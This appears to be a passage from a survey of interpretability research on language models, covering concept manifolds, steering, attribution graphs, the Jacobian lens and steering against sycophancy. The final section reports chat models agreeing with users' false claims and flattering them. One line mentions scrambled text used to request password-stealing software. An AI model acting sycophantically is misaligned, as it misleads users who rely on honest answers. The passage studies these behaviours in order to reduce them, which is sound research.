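Gurnee and colleagues found ten features, in a dictionary of ten million, that each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap and become wider as the count grows. Two or three features are active at a time, and their strengths show where the activation lies between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features gives almost the same curve, with small kinks near the features' own directions. One can therefore describe the same state with ten feature strengths or with one position along the curve.

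The features were more useful for discovery. The researchers first tried to understand the task with probes and swaps alone, but they trained probes for the wrong quantities and did not expect the line width to appear only at line breaks. They found the right features and heads by using an attribution graph, a map of how features influence one another. They still could not tell what the features did from examples of text that activated them, so they had to test the features on text with known line widths.

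The curve made the calculation easier to understand. A boundary head can be described as a large table of interactions between features for counts and features for widths, or as turning one curve to line up with the other. Gurnee and colleagues call the unnecessary detail in the first description a "complexity tax". Avoiding it requires knowing which variable the curve represents and how to order its values. They could describe the model's choice of the word "aluminum" only in terms of features.

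Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examine when autoencoders produce such features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A manifold here is a curve or a low-dimensional curved surface. A small group of features could span the whole subspace containing the manifold and be active together at every point, or each feature could cover one region, as the features for character counts do. They found that in practice autoencoders tend to mix the two, with some features too narrow and others redundant.

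This could explain some failures of steering with single features. A feature that covers one stretch of a curve points away from the rest of it, so a strong push moves the activation off the curve instead of along it. It could also explain why two autoencoders trained on the same activations learn different features, since a curve can be divided in many ways. The character counts may be an exception, because Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes.

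Bhalla and colleagues find groups of features without labels by looking at which ones are active together unusually often or rarely. Features that cover different parts of a curve are seldom active together, while features that jointly span it often are. This method recovered the correct groups in artificial data with known manifolds. They report that similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues relied on, is not always enough. But they consider any search of this kind unreliable for now, because many features in real dictionaries respond to several things at once.

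### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering a model in a straight line from one value to another passes through activations that the model does not normally produce. If the weekdays were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Friday would be only about a fifth of the radius from the centre. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares such straight paths with paths along the curve.

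The interpretability company Goodfire asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 of 32, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. It then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in turn. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Goodfire reports in the accompanying article, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, that straight steering also made words other than days likely.

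To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model assigns without any intervention. At each step, they calculated the distance from the steered probabilities to the nearest point on that curve, and combined these distances over the path into a total that is lower when the outputs are more natural.

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
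|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve was better by a factor of 2.8 on average. But both paths end at the same activation, so the choice makes no difference to someone who only wants to turn Monday into Friday. The curve is also built to pass through the averages for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, which guarantees some of the orderly behaviour in between.

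A test in the opposite direction is less open to this objection. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, without requiring them to lie on the activation curve. The resulting paths still followed the curve better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for the paths and 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, it was 0.47 for the paths and 0.24 for the straight line.

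The method can also make steering more selective. In one experiment, the model learned from its prompt which arbitrary words were neighbours on a 5 × 5 grid. The researchers fitted a curved surface to the activations. Moving along one coordinate of this surface changed the row but left the column nearly unchanged.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar benefit for two properties of a list of numbers. They gave a small Llama model long lists of random integers and calculated the mean and spread of its predictions for the next number. Moving the activations in a straight line to change the mean also increased the spread. Moving them along the curve changed the mean and, within a certain range, kept the spread roughly constant. But the two properties were not fully separable. When the researchers predicted activations for new combinations of mean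 and spread by adding a curve for each, the errors grew with distance from the starting point.

All these methods need someone to put the values in order first. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) aims to remove that requirement by learning the surface from the activations.

### Whether anything lies between Monday and Tuesday

A curve through the points for the seven days also includes activations between them, which may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" shifts Mistral's activation slightly towards Monday and "very late" shifts it towards Wednesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states.

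They steered Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The response of the later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave the smooth response that Wurgaft and colleagues had seen, probably because so few layers remain to process the change. Smooth outputs after steering at a late layer are therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses the values between days.

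The shifts for time of day were real but small, at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Steering the same distance along a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day mostly outside that plane.

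Prompts that left the day uncertain didn't fill the gaps between days either. When a prompt made Monday and Tuesday equally likely, the activation mostly stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved towards the centre. Gupta and colleagues also looked at weekdays in ordinary web text, where the surrounding words often shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

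If the days form seven thin spokes, the feature is strictly a mixture under Engels and colleagues' definition, because each spoke is a line and no two days occur together. The plane would still be useful, because the spokes follow calendar order, but a position between two spokes would not represent a time.

Gupta and colleagues are cautious about the jumps, because researchers do not fully understand why models respond weakly to small changes around natural activations. Part of the pattern also comes from the model's tendency to output the names of days. Weekdays are discrete in ordinary language, so colours or temperatures might behave differently.

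### Other ordered concepts

Researchers may have found circles and curves mainly because these are easy to recognise. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* raises this concern about the weekday circle. The circle is two-dimensional, which makes it easy to plot, and researchers already knew of circles in small networks trained on modular addition. The post suggests that more complicated arrangements are common and that current methods miss them. The search by Engels and colleagues found few interpretable shapes, but they could not tell whether few exist or the method was too weak.

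The post mainly argues that a list of features, with a description of when each is active, is an incomplete explanation. Someone could rebuild the activation space from such a list with the days in a random order around the circle. The features would be the same, but a single rotation would no longer add two days. Superposition explains why the days overlap but not why they are in order. Correlations in the training data can explain some of this order, as the earlier work on Wikipedia passages showed. The post leaves open whether a general theory will explain the rest or each shape will need its own explanation.

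Ordered quantities do not always form clean curves. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three open models. They found one-dimensional curves, with each feature covering one stretch of the curve, only where the model can compute the quantity from the identity of individual tokens. When a quantity requires combining information from several positions, or extracting meaning, its representation had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

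The line-breaking result may also vary between models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the character-count curve in open models. They found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks, so we can't assume that every large model has the same mechanism.

### Emotions and genres

The best evidence on more abstract concepts comes from *Stories in Space* by Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026). They gave a Llama-3.1-8B chat model short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. They did the same for six genres and six arbitrary, seemingly unrelated concepts. Linear probes could predict the ratings from the model's activations while it read only the story.

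The researchers then separately reduced the ratings and the activations to maps with a few dimensions and measured the distances between concepts on each map. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.92 for emotions and 0.89 for genres. The distances between emotions on the ratings map also closely matched those from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words by how pleasant and how arousing they were. For the arbitrary concepts, the correlation was still 0.71, so agreement between the maps alone does not show meaningful structure.

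Steering the model towards one emotion also changed its ratings for others. Steering towards sadness, for example, raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Distances on the map helped to predict these side effects, with a correlation of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres, but left more than half of the variation unexplained for emotions and about four-fifths for genres. The side effects mostly stayed within clusters of related concepts, such as sadness, anger, fear and disgust. For the arbitrary concepts, steering had weaker intended effects and stronger side effects.

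These maps are much looser than a weekday circle or a character-count curve. They show which emotions are close to one another, but they offer no operation as simple as turning a circle by two days. Bigelow and colleagues also steered only with fixed vectors, so their study doesn't show whether following the shape of the map would reduce the side effects. Wurgaft and colleagues say that steering along a curve hasn't been tested on concepts such as refusal, sycophancy and persuasion, and they are unsure whether a single curve or surface is the right way to describe such concepts.

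## The capital of the state containing Dallas: explanations built from groups of features

A curve can replace a list of features only when a concept's values have an order. Dallas, Texas and the idea of a capital city have no order, so an explanation of how a model connects them has to use the features themselves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model may have memorised this answer, or it may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, without writing "Texas".

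### From a prompt to a diagram

The feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, make such steps hard to trace. A sparse autoencoder can describe what an MLP puts out, but not how the MLP computed it. A transcoder is a similar network that receives the MLP's input and learns to predict its output from a few active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to trace circuits in 2024, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version that covers a whole model:

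1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
2. Replace the MLPs with these features. They don't reproduce the MLPs' outputs exactly, so add the missing parts as fixed "error nodes". On this one prompt, the result then matches the original model exactly.
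3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors by which the network rescales activations. Everything between one feature and the next is now linear.
4. Calculate the effect of every active feature on every later one and on the output.
5. Prune the features and connections that matter least to the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
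6. Sort related features into groups by hand and label the groups.

The effect in step 4 is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the weight of its path to the later feature. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 3 and its path to an "Austin"-promoting feature has weight 0.4, while a "capital" feature has strength 2 and its path to the same feature has weight 0.5. They contribute 1.2 and 1.0, so the "Austin" feature receives 2.2 and becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

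A diagram of these effects is called an attribution graph. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group activates the "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

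### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the replacement model, which might work differently from Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the groups of features in Haiku itself. When they pushed the "Dallas" features to negative values, the "Texas" features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

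They then made a second graph, for a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group of "California" features in it. When they suppressed the Texas group in the original prompt and activated the California group, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though features for places that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly.

This swap resembles the interchange interventions on cities, but in those, researchers trained a subspace to produce the right answers. Lindsey and colleagues chose and labelled their groups before they measured the effects of changing them, so the swap's success is better evidence for the explanation, although they had some freedom in choosing the layer and strength of the intervention. Their intervention also guarantees that some of the earlier features respond as the graph predicts, so they rely most on changes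 in the model's answer. They report the swap's effect only on this prompt, so it doesn't test isolation in the sense of the city benchmark.

### What a group adds to its features

The individual features are often narrower than a concept such as "Texas", or respond to other things as well. One Texas feature responds to text about the state's law and government, a legal focus that is irrelevant to the question about Dallas but may matter a great deal in another prompt. In a graph of how a model completes an acronym, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. A "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to the basketball player.

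Grouping features can make up for such mixtures. Suppose four features each have 0.8 units along a shared Texas direction and 0.6 units along a private direction, with all five directions at right angles to each other. In each feature, the private part is three-quarters as long as the shared part. When the four features are added together, the shared part is 3.2 units long and the private part is only 1.2, so the ratio falls to three-eighths.

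Researchers could explain the answer even though the transcoder's dictionary had no single entry that was pure for moving "Texas". Haiku may still have such a direction, because the sum of the features is itself a single direction at any one layer, as with the combined features in the tense and sentiment case.

### What the graph leaves out

If researchers run the replacement model without error nodes or frozen attention, small mistakes accumulate. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement gave the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident. They report no such figure for Haiku, but the transcoder's reconstruction error was larger there, at 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

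The error nodes restore the correct output but don't help explain it, because they have no inputs and no interpretation. Sometimes they hide the whole mechanism. When someone used scrambled capitals and misspellings to ask Haiku for password-stealing software, almost every node on those words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

Frozen attention causes a different gap. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because information arrives from option B. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happens when the model computes where to attend.

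Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well graphs predict the effects of interventions. The calculated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after a change, the responses of the replacement and original models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

Cross-layer features can also make a model's computation appear to have fewer steps than it does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known multi-step calculation, which the transcoder represented as a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this because it uses fewer features. The direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" might be partly a product of the same effect. The swap with California shows that the Texas step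 matters in Haiku, but not how much that step and the direct connections each contribute to the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even those cover a small fraction of what the model does. Smaller diagrams also usually explain less. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses an earlier study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, in which about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour. But the circuits that people interpreted were smaller and scored only 0.21, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour.

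Grouping features depends on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it, but no method produced all the groups they needed, and they think grouping by hand probably loses information. Labels can also be wrong. For two-digit addition, they could check each feature on all 10,000 possible sums. They found that a feature they thought represented any sum ending in 5 actually represented a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common with fuzzier concepts, such as reasons for refusing a request.

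### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a dictionary has several narrow features where a researcher would expect one general feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries had less general features, so training a bigger transcoder reduces the error but makes feature splitting worse.

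In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some examples it should cover. Suppose text about New York has the activation c + n, where c is a unit vector for "US city" and n is a perpendicular unit vector for what is specific to New York. A dictionary with separate entries for c and n needs two active features, each with strength 1. A dictionary with a unit vector along c + n needs only one, with strength √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, whose "US city" feature can stay inactive for New York.

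*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that splitting and absorption both affect ablation. If researchers ablate only one of several split features, they may underestimate how much the model relies on the concept. If they ablate an absorbing feature, such as the one for New York, they may remove several concepts at once. Grouping the split features can fix the first problem. To fix the second, a researcher has to notice that the New York feature belongs in the "US city" group and accept that it also brings in everything specific to New York.

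### Whether an explanation survives a new dictionary

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ, because training starts from random numbers. Another researcher who repeats the training may not find the particular features used in an explanation.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), researchers described each feature of one autoencoder as a combination of a few features from a second, trained with a different seed. These combinations rebuilt 85% of the squared size of the first autoencoder's graph, but only 47% when limited to features that the second autoencoder's own graph had selected. Most of the missing part was on features that had narrowly missed selection.

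The two dictionaries therefore covered much the same space but divided it into different features. This favours explanations based on subspaces over lists of features. It also suggests that a hard cutoff discards features that a group may need. But the experiment used autoencoders at pairs of layers rather than a cross-layer transcoder, and it didn't test whether people would sort the two graphs into the same groups.

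The explanation also depends on the type of dictionary. For a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out an interaction that appears in the longer one, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer. If Haiku or a similar model works that way, the simpler explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

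### When there is only one right set of concepts

More data or better training would help if the activations determined a unique set of concepts. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) study when they do. They treat concepts as hidden causes of the activations and ask whether two different sets of causes could produce exactly the same data.

In a small example, the only possible activations are u and v, and each occurs half the time. The table shows two explanations that fit perfectly.

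| Explanation | Concept | How often it occurs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | c | 1/2 | always u |
| | d | 1/2 | always v |
| Second | a | 3/4 | u two-thirds of the time, otherwise v |
| | b | 1/4 | always v |

Under the second explanation, u occurs 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the time, as it should. But v always indicates concept d under the first explanation, while under the second it is equally likely to come from a or b. We can't tell which explanation is right from any amount of this kind of data.

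A unique answer therefore requires assumptions about how the concepts are distributed and how they produce activations. Squires and Ravikumar prove that, for a broad class of models, one can analyze the two assumptions separately. Each assumption allows certain ways of redefining the concepts. If the only changes allowed by both are harmless ones, such as new names, the concepts are unique.

Suppose the activation is a linear mixture of independent concepts whose strengths are normally distributed with the same spread. Rotating the concept axes gives new concepts whose strengths are also independent and normal, and the activation is still a linear mixture of them. The data then determine the subspace that the concepts span, but not which directions within it are the concepts. If the strengths are independent but not normally distributed, such a rotation generally makes them dependent. One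 can then recover the concepts up to their order and scale, a classic result in statistics.

Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity instead. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the strengths can be recovered uniquely from noisy activations only if the dictionary's directions don't overlap too much. It is unclear whether trained autoencoders meet this condition. Even with the right dictionary, the usual encoder may be too simple to find the right strengths, since it is close to a linear map. The more hopeful result in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, described earlier, assumes that the dictionary describes every input perfectly, which current dictionaries don't do.

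Concepts in language, such as "Texas", "Texan law" and "US state", are correlated and nested, so they can be decomposed in quite different ways. Low reconstruction error therefore does not prove that a dictionary contains the units the model itself uses.

### Later attribution graphs

Several laboratories have replicated and extended the method, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe. Computing a graph has become fairly fast once the transcoders exist. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that graphs of up to 7,500 features took seconds to compute for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters. The method also works outside text. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in an image generator, and its graphs predicted the effects of ablating those features in the original model about as well as cross-layer transcoders had in a language model.

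Human labour is still a bottleneck. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), experts derived the final circuits by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces how much people have to label. *ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that forms the groups and writes their descriptions. Its experiments use the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, so the units don't depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary. Automating the grouping makes it repeatable, although someone still has to decide what makes two units similar.

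### Unspoken words

Researchers have to label a transcoder's features after training. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) started with the labels instead, using the tokens in a Claude model's vocabulary. For each token, they found a vector that represents the model's readiness to output that token, now or later.

To find these vectors, they calculated how a tiny change to an activation would alter the final layer at the same token and at later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over a thousand prompts:

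J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, h_final is the activation at the last layer, and E stands for the average. Combining J with the output-word vectors gives one direction per token, and the method is called the Jacobian lens. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to say "spider" from whatever "spider" does in one particular text.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Because the two vectors can overlap, the researchers first found the combination of "spider" and "ant" that best matches the activation. They swapped the amounts of the two vectors in that combination and left everything outside the vectors' plane unchanged.

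On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the answer "8", and that the swap didn't work only because the "spider" vector contained a little of "8".

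Exchanging France for China changed the model's answers to separate questions about the capital, language and continent. Across 192 such tests, 76 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. In the city benchmark, a swap that changed the language along with the continent counted as a failure. Here the researchers predicted that both would change, because the vector represents the country and later layers derive its attributes. Whether a direction looks entangled therefore depends partly on which variable we think it represents.

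### How much the unspoken words explain

About 25 of these vectors are active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare them to a workspace, a small store of information that many parts of a system can use.

To check that this small part matters, the researchers found directions for intermediate concepts without the lens and split each direction into a workspace part and a remainder. Swapping the workspace part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, although that part held only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the swap from changing the workspace.

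Other calculations bypass the workspace. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed the question, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they made the same replacement and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The character counts from the previous case behave similarly. While the model continued a passage with a fixed line width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. An explanation in terms of unspoken words would therefore leave out the line-breaking calculation.

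The researchers also removed the ten most active vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them in the workspace.

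Each vector has a one-word label, but a concept may need several vectors. After the model had processed only "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". In the basic method, a concept whose name takes more than one token has no vector. Anthropic published the study with invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. Neel Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open model.

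### Removing one direction or ten

A follow-up paper, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, September 2026), showed that removing only one of these vectors can be misleading. Wang and Reid studied two models that apply the same layers repeatedly, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125, and an ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times for each token.

They started with questions the models answered correctly and removed the direction for the concept each question was about. In a second test, they removed the ten-dimensional subspace spanned by the word vectors that best rebuilt each activation. The table shows how many answers remained correct.

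| Model | One direction removed | Ten directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, second pass only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Huginn, all edited passes | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Qwen | 72% | 64% |

Removing ten directions for random words left 87–97% of answers correct, so the number of dimensions removed doesn't by itself explain the losses. Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro's later passes can restore a single missing direction but not the wider subspace. The first test alone would suggest that the concept plays no role in the second pass. Later passes also repaired some swaps. Swapping a concept during the second pass alone changed the answer in 21% of trials, compared with 38% when the swap continued through every later pass.

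The comparison doesn't measure how many dimensions one concept needs, because the ten directions are those that best describe the whole activation and may include the answer and other concepts besides the one in the question. Removing the answer's direction alone, in all the edited passes, left Ouro with only 19% of its answers. The random directions are also a weak baseline, as they were in Henry's ablations.

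In Qwen, which runs each layer only once, removing ten directions did little more damage than removing one. A finding that removing a single direction has no effect is therefore least trustworthy where later computation can rebuild what the researcher removed.

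## Sycophancy in chat models: side effects of changing one behaviour

A chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters its users more than it should. Developers want to reduce this without making the model rude or likely to contradict users who are right. This is hard to do by steering, because sycophantic replies tend to be warm and polite, and a model can use the same words to agree with a false claim as with a true one.

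Sycophancy may not be a single behaviour. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites Ye and colleagues, who conclude from an expert survey that the term covers several distinct behaviours. One of these is giving in when a user pushes back, and the paper found no usable linear direction for it in two small models.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviours. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, and genuine agreement if it agrees with a user who says 6. Adding "You are brilliant" to either answer is sycophantic praise.

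The researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual statements. They kept only questions that the model answered reliably when the prompt contained no opinion, since it might otherwise answer wrongly for lack of knowledge. They independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether praise was present. They found each behaviour's direction in the usual way, by subtracting average activations, which they took from the end of the reply.

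In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, which fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models along these directions. They measured selectivity by dividing the change in the target behaviour by the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours, and averaged this ratio over the layers.

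| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

In the tense and sentiment case, the mean selectivity scores on synthetic sentences were all below 1, but that measure added up the side effects on several concepts.

The experiment's design also favours high ratios for the two kinds of agreement. Because of the filter on questions, the unsteered models agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers could only raise sycophantic agreement and lower genuine agreement. A single direction for general agreement would have given the same result. Steering forwards along it would raise agreement with false claims, while agreement with true ones stayed at its maximum. Steering backwards would lower agreement with true claims, while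 agreement with false ones stayed near zero. The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is more convincing, because steering towards praise could have raised sycophantic agreement but didn't.

A test on 2,451 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, largely avoids this problem. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of its answers and with a true claim in 5.8%.

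| Steering against | Agreement with false claims | Agreement with true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | −4.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Genuine agreement | −0.2 points | −0.9 points |

The first direction looks much more selective when the changes are measured in percentage points, but not when they are measured relative to the starting rates. In relative terms, pushing along the first direction removed about 9% of the sycophantic agreement and 3% of the genuine agreement, while pushing along the second removed about 16% of the genuine agreement and 0.4% of the sycophantic agreement. So the two directions have different effects, though both effects are small.

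### Testing both sides of a question

Researchers often steer against sycophancy with a cruder vector, the difference between activations for disagreement and for agreement. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether such a vector is specific to sycophancy. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct opposite opinions on each of 25 topics, in separate conversations. A model is being sycophantic if it agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On topics such as the shape of the Earth, one of the two claims is true, and a steered model should still agree with it.

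The model agreed 93% of the time on the sycophantic topics, and steering reduced this by 89%. Steering also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round or that the moon landings were real, by 14% from a starting rate of 96%. Testing only the false claims would not reveal this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

The vector is therefore not specific to sycophancy, but its effects are still predictable. Buchan scored each topic by the lower of its two agreement rates, so a topic with rates of 90% and 70% scores 70%. This score correlated at 0.88 with the effect of steering on the original topics. Predictions for 12 new topics correlated at 0.84 with the actual effects.

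The size of the side effect also depended on the prompt. In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to talk like a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, agreement on the sycophantic topics was only 5% even without steering. Steering at half the strength used in the main experiment lowered agreement with true statements by 3% under the casual prompt, but from 100% to 70% under the neutral one.

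Buchan also compared the activations that preceded sycophantic and factual agreement. The two sets varied in mostly different subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But the steering vector projected about equally onto both subspaces. Buchan concludes that the two kinds of agreement can be told apart in the residual stream but that this intervention can't change one separately from the other.

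I don't think the result shows that no direction could separate sycophantic agreement from other agreement. The vector was one that separates agreement from disagreement, so there was no reason to expect it to distinguish between kinds of agreement. The intervention may also have been in the wrong place. Genadi and colleagues, whose work Buchan discusses, could detect sycophancy in several parts of a model but could steer it only through a few attention heads in the middle layers. Buchan's main result also comes from a single model. In Mistral-7B, steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of specificity.

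### Effects that spread between topics

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, find much more entanglement. They represent each behaviour as a plane. To find the plane, they take the difference in activations between matched prompts that encourage and discourage the behaviour, then keep the two directions along which these differences vary most. They then ablate the plane and measure the change in the log-odds of the sycophantic answer over its alternative.

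The paper covers six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It tests sycophancy only in the three smallest and refusal in the others. The sycophancy data cover five topics. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, where a negative number means less sycophancy.

| Plane removed | Geography | History | Mathematics | Science | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | +1.3 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +1.2 | +2.3 |
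| History | −2.6 | −3.1 | −2.5 | −2.4 | −1.7 |
| Mathematics | −3.7 | −3.8 | −3.7 | −3.2 | −2.3 |
| Science | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +1.7 |
| Opinions | −7.6 | −7.8 | −7.4 | −7.1 | −8.3 |

Removing one topic's plane usually changes sycophancy on the other topics by a similar amount. The effects are also asymmetric. Removing the plane for opinions lowers the log-odds of a sycophantic answer on science by 7.1, which cuts the odds more than a thousandfold. Removing the plane for science raises the log-odds for opinions by 1.7.

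Overlap between the planes explains little of this. Sharma and colleagues measure overlap by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between two planes, so 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. History and science have an overlap of 0.83, but removing the plane for science hardly affects history. The researchers propose that a plane's effect also depends on how close it is to the directions that track the model's final decision. For sycophancy, this proposal fits Llama-3-8B well. The planes for science and mathematics are closest to those directions and have the largest effects, while the plane for opinions is furthest away and has the smallest. The proposal doesn't fit Gemma, where the planes for geography and opinions are at almost the same angle but have very different effects.

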